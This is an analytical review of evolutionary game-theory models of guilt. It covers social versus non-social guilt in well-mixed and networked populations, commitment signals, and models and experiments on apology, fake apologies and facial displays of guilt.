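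Adaptive non-social agents are then defenceless against unemotional defectors. A defector earns more than a non-social agent against either kind of partner, because the non-social agent loses γ and cooperates whomever it meets. The social agents' checks, which seem wasteful while everyone is guilt-prone, had kept the defectors out. After the defectors have taken over, adaptive social guilt can return if γ and γs are low enough, and the cycle can start again.

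Unconditional cooperators can also allow defectors to spread. Against a cooperative partner, an adaptive social agent differs from an unemotional cooperator only in the first round, when it saves c by defecting but then loses γ + γs to guilt. If γ + γs is greater than c, cooperating from the start gives a higher payoff. But adaptive social guilt can hold off persistent non-social agents only if γ is greater than c, so a γ high enough to keep them out also gives unconditional cooperators an advantage. Defectors exploit those cooperators even more easily than they exploit agents with non-social guilt.

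### Results when everyone can meet everyone

Cimpeanu and colleagues calculated how often each strategy would prevail in a well-mixed population of 100 agents, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The table gives the percentages for ten rounds, b = 2 and c = 1.

| γ | γs | C | D | DGDN | DGCN | DGDS | DGCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 52 | 21 | 0 | 24 | 3 |
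| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 77 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 73 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper concludes that non-social guilt does not evolve in a well-mixed population. This is true of adaptive non-social guilt, which never exceeds 1 per cent there. But when guilt reduces payoffs only slightly, persistent non-social agents, which feel guilty but cooperate no more than agents without guilt, prevail up to 21 per cent of the time. They invade by exploiting adaptive social agents. Unemotional defectors later replace them, because they earn slightly more by losing nothing to guilt.

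Adaptive social guilt does best when γ is close to c, provided that the social cost is low. When γ is lower, persistent guilty defectors exploit this strategy, and as γ rises above c, unconditional cooperators have a growing advantage. Neither has much advantage when γ is near c. Raising b from 2 to 4 increases the overall level of cooperation.

In the last row of the table, unemotional defectors prevail almost all the time, even though γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.5 satisfy all three conditions. Risk dominance shows which of two changes is more likely, but both can be extremely unlikely. With these payoffs, the fixation formula gives the following chances.

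| Everyone has | A single newcomer has | Chance that the newcomer's strategy takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive social guilt | Unemotional defection | About 1 in 10 billion |
| Adaptive social guilt | Adaptive non-social guilt | About 1 in 20 |
| Adaptive social guilt | Unemotional cooperation | About 1 in 11 |
| Adaptive non-social guilt | Unemotional defection | About 2 in 3 |
| Unemotional cooperation | Unemotional defection | About 2 in 3 |
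| Unemotional defection | Adaptive social guilt | About 1 in 880,000 |

Adaptive social guilt strongly resists unemotional defectors, but the two other cooperative strategies easily replace it, and defectors quickly replace those. The population then stays with defection, because a lone adaptive social agent loses half a unit every round by checking partners who never feel guilty. At least 43 of the 100 agents must share its strategy before it earns more than the defectors. If checking were free, two agents would be enough, and a single newcomer's strategy would take over the population about one time in 15.

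The range of guilt costs from 1.06 to 3.5 is therefore a poor guide to how well social guilt does when γs is 0.5. At a guilt cost of 1.5, even a social cost of 0.1, a tenth of the cost of watering a garden, cut social guilt's share from 51 to 24 per cent. Social guilt loses its pairwise advantage at the limit of 0.72, but in a population of this size it becomes rare well before that.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

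The restriction to thresholds of zero and infinity is probably the least serious limitation. Pereira and colleagues also tried thresholds in between, in the version where guilt depends on the partner. In that version, an adaptive agent with threshold G defects G + 1 times before it changes, and it is risk-dominant over both kinds of defector if γ is between c and (Ω − G − 1)(b − c). With ten rounds, b = 2, c = 1 and a guilt cost of 1.1, the threshold can therefore be as high as 7. Adaptive guilt remained common over a wide range of thresholds, but agents with high thresholds spent more rounds defecting. Cooperation was highest at the lowest threshold where adaptive guilt was close to its most common.

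However, those simulations had no social cost. All the guilt-prone agents in a population also had the same threshold, so none could gain by being slightly slower to feel guilty than the others. Pereira and colleagues left competition between agents with different thresholds for later work, and Cimpeanu and colleagues went back to the two extremes.

A more important simplification is that agents in the model never defect by mistake, so a guilt-prone agent who meant to cooperate would never have anything to feel guilty about. Cimpeanu and colleagues leave out such agents because they would behave exactly like unemotional cooperators. As a result, every agent that feels guilt in their model begins by defecting, even against a partner who cooperates. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) describes three effects of guilt: it discourages wrongdoing, it leads wrongdoers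 to apologise or make amends, and it affects how other people judge and punish them when they are aware of it. The model covers the second and a little of the third. The prospect of guilt can stop an agent from defecting again, but it never prevents the first defection, although Trivers's theory is best known for its account of deterrence.

Guilt would also have more uses if agents could make mistakes. If Nora fell ill one weekend, guilt might lead her to make it up to Ben before he stopped watering her garden. It is hard to guess whether this would help social or non-social guilt more. Non-social agents would repair their own mistakes without having to check anything, but they would remain just as easy to exploit.

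The model also assumes that an adaptive social agent always knows whether its partner felt guilty, and that no partner can fake guilt without losing γ. Suppose instead that the agent mistook an unemotional defector for a guilty one 5 per cent of the time. With γ = 1.5, it would lose 10.5 units per mistake, because it would feel guilty itself and then cooperate nine times with a partner that kept defecting. That averages about half a unit per match against defectors, roughly what it would lose to a social cost of 0.05 in every round. The defectors would also gain from these mistakes. In the model, a higher social cost doesn't make an agent's observations more accurate, so the model can't be used to estimate how much observation is worthwhile.

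Two social agents also pose a puzzle, because each feels guilty only if the other does. This rule is equally consistent with both feeling guilty and with neither doing so, and if each waited for a sign from the other, both would go on defecting. The matrix assumes that both feel guilty. The 2023 manuscript avoids the problem by making an agent feel guilty if its partner *would* feel guilty after a wrongdoing. But then the agent must know what its partner is disposed to feel, which is harder to observe than an apology.

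The most questionable assumption may be how often agents incur the social cost, γ. An adaptive social agent incurs it every round against an unemotional defector, but only once per match against everyone else. The rationale may be that an agent that has settled into cooperation can stop checking, while one that faces a defector has to keep looking for signs of guilt. But the agent also incurs the cost only once against a persistent guilty defector, even though that defector exploits it for the rest of the match and so gives it the most reason to keep checking. Persistent social agents incur the cost every round against everyone.

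The choice of when to charge the social cost has a large effect. With ten rounds, b = 2 and c = 1, charging both social strategies once per match, whoever the partner was, would raise the limit on γs from 0.72 to about 3.8. Charging them every round in every match would lower it to about 0.38. A figure for the social cost therefore means little without the rule for charging it. Different rules should also change the simulated results, which can be checked with the data and code that Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han published in *Evolutionary advantage of guilt*.

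### A model of a mind, or reciprocity?

Social guilt protects an agent by withholding cooperation from partners who don't cooperate, and tit-for-tat does the same just by copying the partner's last move. A version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round would behave exactly like adaptive social guilt against the two unemotional strategies, cooperating with the cooperator from the second round on and defecting against the defector in every round.

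Two tit-for-tat players who both begin by defecting copy each other's defections until the match ends and get nothing. Two adaptive social agents see each other's guilt, switch to cooperation and get 9 − γ − γs each over ten rounds. Seeing guilt lets each agent know that the other is ready to stop defecting before the other has cooperated even once, which it could not learn by copying moves.

The same sensitivity makes adaptive social agents easier to fool. If Ben never waters Nora's garden but looks sorry every Monday, she would stop watering his under tit-for-tat but keep watering it for nine weekends under adaptive social guilt. Her only protection is that looking sorry lowers Ben's payoff by γ each time.

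The model leaves out tit-for-tat that begins by cooperating, which might do better than social guilt. Two such tit-for-tat players get 10 each over ten rounds. If one meets an adaptive social agent that defects once and then keeps cooperating, each gets 9 before the social agent's costs are subtracted. Tit-for-tat would earn more than adaptive social guilt against either partner whenever guilt or attention has a cost. A fair comparison would also include a cost for tit-for-tat to observe its partner's actions, though actions are usually easier to observe than feelings. Without that comparison, the model shows that conditional guilt can do better than unconditional guilt, but not that it does better than reciprocity without guilt.

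Mistakes might also change this. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they can keep taking turns defecting. A player using a variant called contrite tit-for-tat accepts retaliation for its own mistakes and does not retaliate in turn. This player needs to remember who was at fault, but doesn't need to know how anyone feels.

Adaptive social guilt does not require theory of mind either. An agent could follow the strategy by checking whether its partner had just cooperated or paid γ. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* explains that evolutionary games consist of players, strategies and payoffs, and cannot represent an actor's emotional state. If selection favours a behaviour in a model, and guilt causes that behaviour in people, then selection should favour guilt too. This reasoning works for guilt in general, but it cannot show which beliefs a guilty person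 needs, because agents with different beliefs could behave identically.

An agent that really modelled its partner's mind would do better than the one in the model, because it could tell a partner who was about to cooperate from one who felt guilty but meant to defect again. The guilt cost γ must be greater than c only because adaptive social agents can't make that distinction. Agents that could recognise intentions would not need such a high guilt cost, and might have good reason to accept a higher social cost. Pereira and colleagues say that recognising intentions should matter when people judge one another, but did not build it into their agents.

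The model's social guilt also differs from that of the second Nora, who feels guilty because Ben will feel betrayed. In the model, she would feel guilty because he had watered her garden, or because he felt guilty himself about not watering it. If he had neglected her garden and felt no guilt, she would feel none either, however much he had been counting on her to water his. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe social guilt as "more akin to a norm", which seems right, because the rule is to feel guilty only towards people who keep the rules themselves or are sorry when they break them.

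## How networks change which kind of guilt survives

In a well-mixed population, non-social guilt almost never lasts, because defectors can exploit anyone who feels it. But people usually deal with a limited circle. If Nora exchanges favours only with the people next door, a defector across town can't exploit her. Theorists represent this with a structured population, a network in which agents play only with those they are linked to. Cooperators can then form clusters and benefit from one another's cooperation, an effect called network reciprocity.

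### The edge of a cluster

In a grid of gardens, everyone has four neighbours. Everyone west of a straight line waters their neighbours' gardens, and everyone east of it waters none. Nora lives just west of the line, so three of her neighbours water for her and one does not. She gains b from each of those three and loses c for each of the four gardens she waters, which leaves her with 3b − 4c. The defector across the line gets b from her and nothing from his other neighbours, so Nora earns more than he does if b is greater than 2c. In a well-mixed population, defectors earn more than plain cooperators however large b is.

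The guilt model's payoffs give the results below for three strategies along such a line, averaged over ten rounds with c = 1, a guilt cost of 1.5 and a social cost of 0.1.

| Strategy west of the line | Its payoff, b = 2 | Defector opposite, b = 2 | Its payoff, b = 4 | Defector opposite, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemotional cooperation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Adaptive non-social guilt | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
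| Adaptive social guilt | 2.1 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |

When b is 2, only adaptive social agents earn more than the defectors they face. When b is 4, all three strategies do. Adaptive non-social agents are ahead at a straight line if

γ < (Ω − 1)(b − 2c)/2

With ten rounds and c = 1, the right-hand side is 0 when b is 2 and 9 when b is 4.

A straight line is a favourable case for cooperators, however. To earn as much as a nearby defector, a plain cooperator needs 4c/b more cooperating neighbours than the defector has, which means two more when b is 2 and one more when b is 4. Nora has two more at the line but would have only one more at the corner of a block. A defector inside the cluster does even better. When b is 4, he gets 16 from his four cooperating neighbours, while each of them gets 8, so they will probably copy him.

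Adaptive social agents don't have this weakness, because an unemotional defector gets nothing from them wherever it is in the network. But every round they incur the social cost of watching neighbours who never feel guilty. They can withstand a higher social cost when more of their neighbours share their strategy. In the next table, the remaining neighbours are unemotional defectors, b = 2 and the guilt cost is 1.5.

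| Neighbours who also have adaptive social guilt | Social cost below which the agent earns more than 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.24 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.68 |
| 3 of 4 | 1.73 |

In a two-by-two block, every agent has two neighbours like itself, so four adaptive social agents can earn more than the defectors around them at a social cost of 0.5. In the well-mixed population of 100, it took 43 such agents to earn more than the defectors.

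### The two networks

Cimpeanu and colleagues ran the six strategies on two kinds of network. One was a square lattice of 30 by 30 agents, like the grid of gardens but with opposite edges joined, so each of the 900 agents had four neighbours. The other was a scale-free network of 1,000 agents, in which most agents have few links and a few, called hubs, have far more.

They built the scale-free networks by adding agents one at a time and linking each to two existing agents. An existing agent's chance of being chosen was proportional to its number of links, so one with 20 links was ten times as likely to be chosen as one with two. The average was again about four links per agent.

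Each agent started with one of the six strategies, chosen at random. In each step, agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbours and added up their payoffs. Each agent then compared its total with that of a randomly chosen neighbour and might copy the neighbour's strategy, by the same rule as in the well-mixed population. Each simulation lasted a million steps, and the results are averages over the last 100,000. For each combination of costs, there were 30 runs on the lattice and 200 on scale-free networks (20 on each of ten networks).

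### Which strategies prevailed

| Network | b | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 2 | Adaptive social guilt dominated for γ from about 1 to 8 when γs was 0 or 0.1 |
| Lattice | 4 | Unemotional cooperators dominated over a wide range of both costs, and adaptive social guilt when γ was high enough |
| Scale-free | 2 | Similar to the lattice, with slightly less cooperation when γs was 0.5 |
| Scale-free | 4 | More cooperation than on the lattice, and non-social guilt was common throughout the range of costs |

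The range from 1 to 8 is close to the range in which adaptive social guilt is risk-dominant over every kind of defector. But in a well-mixed population with a guilt cost of 1.5 and a social cost of 0.1, adaptive social guilt prevailed only 24 per cent of the time.

The difference probably comes from what happens once defectors start replacing social agents. In a well-mixed population, defectors take over completely. On a lattice, they may take over only one patch while social agents survive next to it. Those social agents can then retake the patch, instead of having to spread again from a single newcomer.

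Non-social guilt also survived on the lattice at moderate guilt costs, when the social cost was 0.1, 0.5 or 1, but it did not become a major strategy there.

On the lattice with b = 4, Cimpeanu and colleagues found that a high γ (the payoff lost to guilt) favoured social guilt. This result is harder to explain, because plain cooperators earn more than adaptive social agents along a straight boundary between the two, and their lead grows with γ. The order in which strategies die out may explain it. A higher γ makes social agents slower to displace defectors, which gives the defectors more time to eliminate the plain cooperators. Social agents would then have no cooperative rivals left once they won.

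### Why hubs matter

Suppose that a hub has 20 neighbours and b is 4. If the hub defects while its neighbours cooperate, it gets 80 and they soon copy it. Once they all defect, it gets nothing, and it may then copy a neighbour who earns more by cooperating with others. If the hub cooperates and its neighbours copy it, it keeps getting 60. Because its neighbours copy it, a hub can keep a high payoff only by cooperating. In earlier models without guilt, cooperators could also form clusters around hubs in this way.

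This may also explain why non-social guilt was common at both low and high guilt costs. A hub with adaptive non-social guilt gets 51 from 20 neighbours like itself when γ is 1.5, and 34 even when γ is 10. A neighbour with only two links can get at most 8, so it will almost certainly copy the hub at either value of γ. The hub's loss from a higher γ therefore makes little difference, though the same loss would matter between two agents on a lattice. Which cooperative strategy spreads may depend partly on which one the hubs happened to start with.

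A hub also loses more in total to social guilt than a less connected player does, because it has to monitor every neighbour. If the social cost is 0.5 per neighbour, a hub with adaptive social guilt surrounded by 20 unemotional defectors loses 10 units to it every round. A hub with non-social guilt would do even worse among those defectors, but among cooperators it avoids the social cost.

### What guilt adds to the network

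Networks can support cooperation without guilt, so a high level of cooperation on a network doesn't show that guilt produced it. In some of their plots for scale-free networks, Cimpeanu and colleagues mark the level of cooperation that network reciprocity achieves alone. Guilt's contribution is the gap between this line and total cooperation. They don't quantify the gap or discuss how it varies with the two costs, and their plots for lattices have no such line.

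Cimpeanu and colleagues compare the two networks and attribute the higher cooperation on scale-free networks at b = 4 to the success of non-social guilt. That may be partly right, but scale-free networks would probably have had more cooperation even without it, because of their hubs. Non-social agents could also have replaced plain cooperators who would have cooperated just as much.

Guilt's effect is clearest on the lattice when b is 2. Plain cooperators only match defectors' payoffs along a straight boundary and earn less than them at corners, so the network gives them little protection. Adaptive social agents earn more than defectors in both places, and they dominate.

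When b is 4, plain cooperators are the most common strategy on much of the lattice. They may still have needed guilt, because they began alongside social agents, who could have removed the defectors for them. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak showed in 2006 that, under this kind of copying rule, having a fixed number of neighbours does not help plain cooperators in such a game if payoffs affect copying only slightly. Payoffs affect copying much more strongly in the guilt simulations, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason not to assume that the cooperators would have won alone.

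A lattice can sustain cooperation without guilt in at least some games. In the simulations in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026), clusters of cooperators stopped defectors from taking over completely, as they could in a well-mixed population. However, the environment in that model responded to the agents' behaviour, so its results cannot serve as the missing baseline for the guilt model. A direct test would run only unemotional cooperators and defectors, using the guilt model's lattice, payoffs and copying rule.

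### Is non-social guilt protected or sheltered?

Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute the survival of non-social guilt to clustering. They examined which agents were neighbours and found that guilt-prone agents could coexist with each other and with unemotional cooperators. In their abstract they emphasise clusters of guilt-prone agents, but in describing the lattice they also give a large role to unemotional cooperators, whom the network shields from defectors.

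The payoffs suggest that non-social guilt survives mainly when cooperators surround the agents who feel it. Defectors can exploit non-social agents almost as easily as plain cooperators, and non-social agents also lose γ. Along a straight boundary with defectors, when b = 4, plain cooperators earn 4 units more than the defectors they face, while non-social agents with a guilt cost of 1.5 earn only 3 more. A cluster that can protect non-social agents from defectors can therefore protect plain cooperators slightly better.

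Agents with non-social guilt have one advantage over plain cooperators because they defect in the first round. With b = 4, a lone non-social agent among plain cooperators earns more than they do if γ is below 2. As non-social agents spread, more of their neighbours also defect in the first round, and the advantage shrinks. Along a straight boundary between the two groups, plain cooperators earn more even if γ is 0. A few non-social agents could therefore persist among plain cooperators, but they would gain from the first-round defection rather than from guilt.

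Social agents can also shelter non-social ones. Deep inside a cluster, where everyone is ready to cooperate, non-social agents earn more because they don't incur the social cost, but social agents usually earn more next to a defector. For example, at a guilt cost of 1.5 and with b = 2, an agent with one defecting neighbour and three adaptive social ones does better with social guilt as long as γs is below about 0.8. So Nora can safely feel guilty without checking on her neighbours if the people at the edge of the neighbourhood check on theirs.

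We cannot tell from the observed clusters which kind of neighbour matters most. Cimpeanu and colleagues chose typical runs in which several strategies survived, and agents that copy their neighbours will end up in clusters whether or not the clusters protect them. Removing one strategy at a time would be more informative, because non-social guilt might collapse without plain cooperators, without social agents, or only without both. Cimpeanu and colleagues have already published some of the data needed, from separate runs on scale-free networks in which only one kind of guilt was present.

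### Changing networks, mistakes and other rules

The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who has modelled the evolution of guilt, warns in Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* against drawing strong conclusions from a single study, because simulations depend on many assumptions. Several assumptions matter here, even before considering whether the results apply to real people.

The network runs differ from the well-mixed calculation in more than network structure. The well-mixed percentages are for 100 agents who average their payoffs, and each new strategy starts with a single agent. The networks have 900 or 1,000 agents who add their payoffs up, so a lead of one unit per neighbour becomes a lead of four on the lattice. That raises the chance of copying from 73 to 98 per cent. Each strategy also starts with about a sixth of the agents, which makes it easier for social guilt to spread than if it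 started with one. The main article does not mention random changes of strategy in the network runs, though the published code has a setting for them. Without such changes, defectors who had died out could never return to exploit the plain cooperators.

Adding up payoffs is especially important on scale-free networks because it makes hubs so influential. If agents compared their average payoff per neighbour, a hub would have no automatic lead. In 2007, Naoki Masuda showed that charging agents for each link can also remove the advantage these networks give to plain cooperators. The social cost is a charge of this kind, but it applies only to social agents.

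Cimpeanu and colleagues did not test other copying rules. In the most studied alternative, an agent gives up its place and its neighbours compete to fill it, with more successful neighbours more likely to win. When payoffs only slightly affect who wins, this rule favours plain cooperators if b/c is greater than the number of neighbours. On a lattice with four neighbours, b = 4 is exactly at that limit. Under this rule, cooperators might depend less on guilt, and non-social agents might have more cooperators to shelter among.

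The networks also never change, so an agent can't leave a neighbour who exploits it. If Nora could stop dealing with anyone who failed to water her garden, she wouldn't need to know whether they felt guilty. Being able to leave might therefore protect non-social guilt better than a fixed cluster does, though agents would have to keep track of what their neighbours do. It could also help exploiters, who could find new partners whenever old ones left. The guilt model hasn't been run under these conditions, so we don't know which effect would be larger.

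Mistakes would probably do less damage at the edge of a cluster than among defectors. Suppose again that an adaptive social agent mistakes a defector for a guilty partner 5 per cent of the time. With one defecting neighbour and a guilt cost of 1.5, that lowers its payoff by about 0.05 per round, which is small compared with the 2.1 it earns on a straight edge when b is 2. Failing to notice guilt could be more harmful, because most of its neighbours are social agents like itself, and it would go on defecting against partners who were ready to cooperate.

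Networks may matter less for cooperation among agents that reason about their choices than among agents that copy others. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) simulated agents that chose rationally by their own values, which could include concern for others. Among these agents, cooperation was only slightly more common in structured populations than in well-mixed ones, whereas structure made a marked difference to agents with limited rationality. The agents in the guilt model follow fixed strategies, so the model may overstate how much networks affect people, who can adjust to each partner.

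Experiments with people give mixed results. In 2012, Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and his colleagues had 1,229 students play a prisoner's dilemma either on a lattice or on a network with hubs, and cooperation settled at about the same low level on both. Two years later, David Rand and his colleagues found that fixed networks did sustain cooperation, but only when b/c was greater than the number of neighbours. Neither experiment measured guilt.

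## Signals of guilt as a substitute for mind-reading

Agents with adaptive social guilt incur the social cost γs to learn whether their partners feel guilty. They might learn this from a display of guilt. Suppose Ben neglects Nora's garden and hangs his head the next time he sees her. She can keep watering his garden by following a rule such as "forgive a neighbour who hangs his head". Following this rule doesn't require any belief about what he believes, or even about what he feels.

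A display of guilt can't fully replace mind-reading, since Nora can't see Ben's face while he is on the train. It could still be enough for deciding whom to trust after a lapse.

### Cues, signals and honest signals

A cue is anything an observer can learn from, whether or not it exists to inform anyone. For example, dry soil is a cue to Ben that Nora stayed in. A signal is a feature or behaviour that exists at least partly because of how others respond to it. An honest signal reliably accompanies what observers take it to show.

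Julle-Danière, Whitehouse and colleagues (2020), in *Are there non-verbal signals of guilt?*, set three conditions for calling a behaviour a signal of guilt. People must reliably show it when they feel guilty, observers must recognise it as guilt, and it must influence what the observers do.

A cue can turn into a signal. If guilty people happen to blush, and others forgive those who blush, selection favours more visible blushing and, where it is possible, blushing without guilt.

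### Frank's commitment argument

Frank was interested in ventures that require people to commit to something they will later prefer not to do. Suppose Nora and Ben agree to water each other's gardens while they are on holiday, Nora in June and Ben in July. By July, Nora has already had Ben's help and gains nothing by returning it. If Ben foresees this, he won't water her garden in June, and both gardens will dry out. But if Nora would feel guilty about breaking the agreement, and would find that guilt worse than the effort of watering, she will water his garden. If Ben can tell this about her, he will water hers in June.

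For this to work, Ben must be able to detect Nora's guilt. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* defines a commitment as a signal, sent before a game, that makes an option relatively more attractive to the sender and leads the receiver to expect the sender to choose it. Guilt that nobody could detect would change Nora's incentives but not Ben's expectations.

Frank's argument doesn't require the same people to keep meeting. In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue that commitment can evolve without repetition or a structured population in games where one player moves after the other, such as the trust game. They think such games explain more about human morality, including honesty and vengefulness, than the prisoner's dilemma does.

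According to Ramsey and Deem, Frank suggested two ways for others to find out who is trustworthy. On the reputation pathway, people who resist temptation become known for it. On the sincere-manner pathway, emotions cause involuntary expressions that are hard to fake. Ramsey and Deem object that a reputation for keeping agreements doesn't reveal whether someone keeps them out of guilt, sympathy or fear, so the reputation pathway would not favour guilt in particular. The sincere-manner pathway could favour guilt, but only if guilt has its own recognisable sign.

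In his 1988 book, Frank allowed for the effort of inspecting people, and his reasoning also works with the garden payoffs. Suppose people choose their partners, and inspecting someone for signs of guilt is always accurate but lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.5. A cooperator who inspects finds another cooperator and earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. One who trusts everybody earns 2*h* − 1 on average, where *h* is the proportion of cooperators, so inspection is worthwhile only if *h* is below 0.75.

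The population should settle at about three-quarters cooperators. Below that share, cooperators inspect, so defectors are left with one another and earn 0, and cooperators spread. Defectors spread above it because nobody inspects and they can exploit those who trust them. This might help explain why people who feel little guilt have not died out.

Some evidence suggests that people can tell whom to trust. In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The players then predicted better than chance who would defect. But they may have noticed friendliness, or what people said about their plans, rather than a disposition to feel guilty.

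### Keeping out the fakers

If cheats can copy a display of guilt without losing anything, others can no longer use it to decide whom to trust. An apology is easy to fake, since a defector can say sorry, regain its partner's trust and defect again.

People can show that they feel guilty through displays that are hard to fake or through apologies that require a sacrifice. O'Connor argued in *The Evolution of Guilt* (2016) that if guilt lets people show remorse honestly, it could evolve even when apologies require no sacrifice. The forum post *Guilt* argues that guilt is most credible when it leads to visible behaviour that no sensible cheat would want to copy, such as hurting oneself or giving up pleasures and status.

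An apology that takes effort puts off cheats more than anyone else because they gain less from being forgiven. O'Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, imagines that Bob earns a cupcake a day at a cupcake factory and steals an extra one. He offers to clean the whole factory to prove his remorse. The effort is well worth it if he keeps his job and works there honestly for years, but not if he plans to steal again tomorrow and gains only one more cupcake. If his employer can partly tell whether his remorse is real, cleaning one floor might be enough.

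### A model of apology and forgiveness

Sarita Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor combined the two remedies in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*. Their agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, each one unit higher than in Nora and Ben's game. After every round, the match continues with probability *n*, so it lasts 1/(1 − *n*) rounds on average. Unlike the agents in the guilt model, these agents err with probability *a*, defecting when they mean to cooperate or cooperating when they mean to defect.

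Besides unconditional cooperators and defectors, the model has three strategies:

| Strategy | What it does |
|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the match |
| Guilt-prone | Plays grim trigger, but apologises when it defects and goes back to cooperating with a partner that apologises |
| Faker | Always defects and always apologises for it |

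Each apology costs *c*. Guilt-prone agents always convince their partners, while a faker's apology works with probability *p*.

Suppose matches last 20 rounds on average (*n* = 0.95) and agents make mistakes 1 per cent of the time. Two grim-trigger agents get about 35 each over a match, because one mistake ends their cooperation for good. Two guilt-prone agents get 39.8 each, close to the 40 they would get if nobody made mistakes.

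Suppose a faker meets a guilt-prone agent, and its apologies work 95 per cent of the time. If apologising doesn't reduce its payoff, the faker gets 40.4. That is more than guilt-prone agents get from one another, so fakers can invade. If each apology reduces either agent's payoff by 0.2, a fifth of what Nora gives up to water a garden, the faker gets only 36.4. It apologises in nearly every round, 99 times as often as a guilt-prone agent, and loses about 4 units over the match. A guilt-prone agent loses only about 0.04 because it apologises only for the occasional mistake.

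The payoff formulas in *When It’s Good to Feel Bad* simplify to a condition for a guilt-prone population to resist a few fakers:

1 + *c* > 2(1 − *n*) / (1 − *nq*), where *q* = *p* + *a*(1 − *p*)

Here *q* is the chance that a partner who trusts a faker in one round still trusts it in the next. The table gives some results for *a* = 0.01.

| Average number of rounds | Share of fake apologies that agents must catch if apologies are free | Minimum cost of an apology if they catch only 5% |
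|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.38 |
| 20 | 5.3% | 0.03 |
| 50 | 2.1% | None |

In long relationships, agents don't need to be good at reading guilt, because a faker has to be convincing repeatedly. If each fake apology has a 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that ten in a row will work is only about 60 per cent. Nora could therefore rely on a crude reading of Ben's face if they will be neighbours for years, but with a tenant who is leaving next month, she would need to read guilt more accurately or require an apology that involves a greater sacrifice.

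The fakers in this model keep making costly apologies even after their partners have stopped believing them. If they stopped at that point, the minimum cost for 20 rounds would rise from about 0.03 to 0.06.

### How likely is guilt to evolve?

A population that can resist a few fakers may still not evolve easily, because unconditional defection is always stable too. Rosenstock and O'Connor therefore simulated evolution from random mixtures of cooperators, defectors, fakers and guilt-prone agents. With matches of 20 rounds, guilt took over most often at a cost of 0.4 when fakes worked 95 per cent of the time, and at 0.2 when they worked 90 per cent of the time. These costs are well above the minimum needed for stability against a few fakers, probably because a random mixture can contain many. When fakes worked less than 90 per cent of the time, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve.

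Apologies also lower guilt-prone agents' payoffs when they meet defectors, because the formulas deduct for an apology whenever such an agent defects, even in retaliation. If everyone else always defects, guilt-prone agents must make up about 5 per cent of the population to earn more than the defectors when there is no deduction for apologising, and about 21 per cent when the deduction is 0.2 per apology. They would avoid most of this loss if they apologised only for their own mistakes.

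Guilt evolved more often if each apology lowered a faker's payoff more than a guilt-prone agent's. This could happen if people demand more from someone who seems insincere. Adding grim trigger helped guilt evolve when apologies lowered payoffs only a little, because grim trigger punished defectors and fakers. When apologies lowered payoffs more, grim trigger often won instead.

Rosenstock and O'Connor conclude that guilty apology is most likely to evolve when relationships are long, guilt is hard to fake and apologies do not require too great a sacrifice. They point out that their guilt-prone strategy combines apologising with forgiving those who apologise, but do not explain how the two came together. Part of the explanation could be that onlookers were already empathic, as Ramsey and Deem propose.

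Apology is one way to stop a single mistake from ruining a relationship. An agent could also retaliate only after two defections, or occasionally overlook one. Rosenstock and O'Connor reply that guilt did evolve, so the task is to find conditions under which it would have been advantageous, not to prove that nothing else could have served the same purpose.

The model also assumes that genuine apologies never fail. In practice, a suspicious observer who catches more fake apologies will probably also turn away more people who are sorry. Reading guilt takes these agents no effort, however accurate they are, so the model can't show how much effort an agent should put into it.

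### Is there a guilty face?

Whether people can read guilt from a face is uncertain. Julle-Danière and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants chose from a list of emotions to label photographs of three plausible guilt displays, based on self-contempt, sympathy and pain. Participants did not identify any of the three as guilt.

Julle-Danière and colleagues suspected that posed photographs were the problem, so they filmed people who had just been made to feel guilty. They asked 131 participants to write about a time when they had felt either guilty or proud, and to save the text on a memory stick. The experimenter told those in the guilt group that the stick was now corrupt and everyone's data was lost, and implied that it was their fault. Their average self-rated guilt doubled from 1.35 to 2.7, and shame and distress also rose.

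The researchers coded the films frame by frame. The guilt group frowned in 19 per cent of frames, compared with the 8 per cent expected from the proud group. The guilt group also touched their necks in about 2 per cent of frames, while the others almost never did. They looked to the right more often too, but the laptop was probably on that side.

In a second study, 114 judges each watched 20 of the films without sound. The researchers told them that every person had just wiped important information from a memory stick. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges rated the guilt group's guilt at 36 on average and the proud group's at 19. They saw more guilt in people who frowned and touched their necks. Across the 69 films, the judges' ratings correlated with how guilty people said they felt (r = 0.465).

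This is reasonable evidence that observers can distinguish someone in trouble from someone who is not, but much weaker evidence for a signal of guilt. The correlation combines both groups, and self-reported guilt no longer predicted the ratings once the researchers controlled for group. The 19 people in the guilt group who reported no increase in guilt also frowned more than those who reported one, in 29 per cent of frames compared with 17 per cent. Frowning and neck-touching may therefore be signs of stress at being accused. A comparison group who were upset but blameless would help to settle this.

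The judges had no decision to make about the people they watched, so the study did not test whether the display changes what observers do. Nobody was faking guilt, so it can't be used to estimate *p*, the chance that a fake succeeds. The two people who coded the films agreed less closely than researchers normally require, and Julle-Danière and colleagues call their results preliminary.

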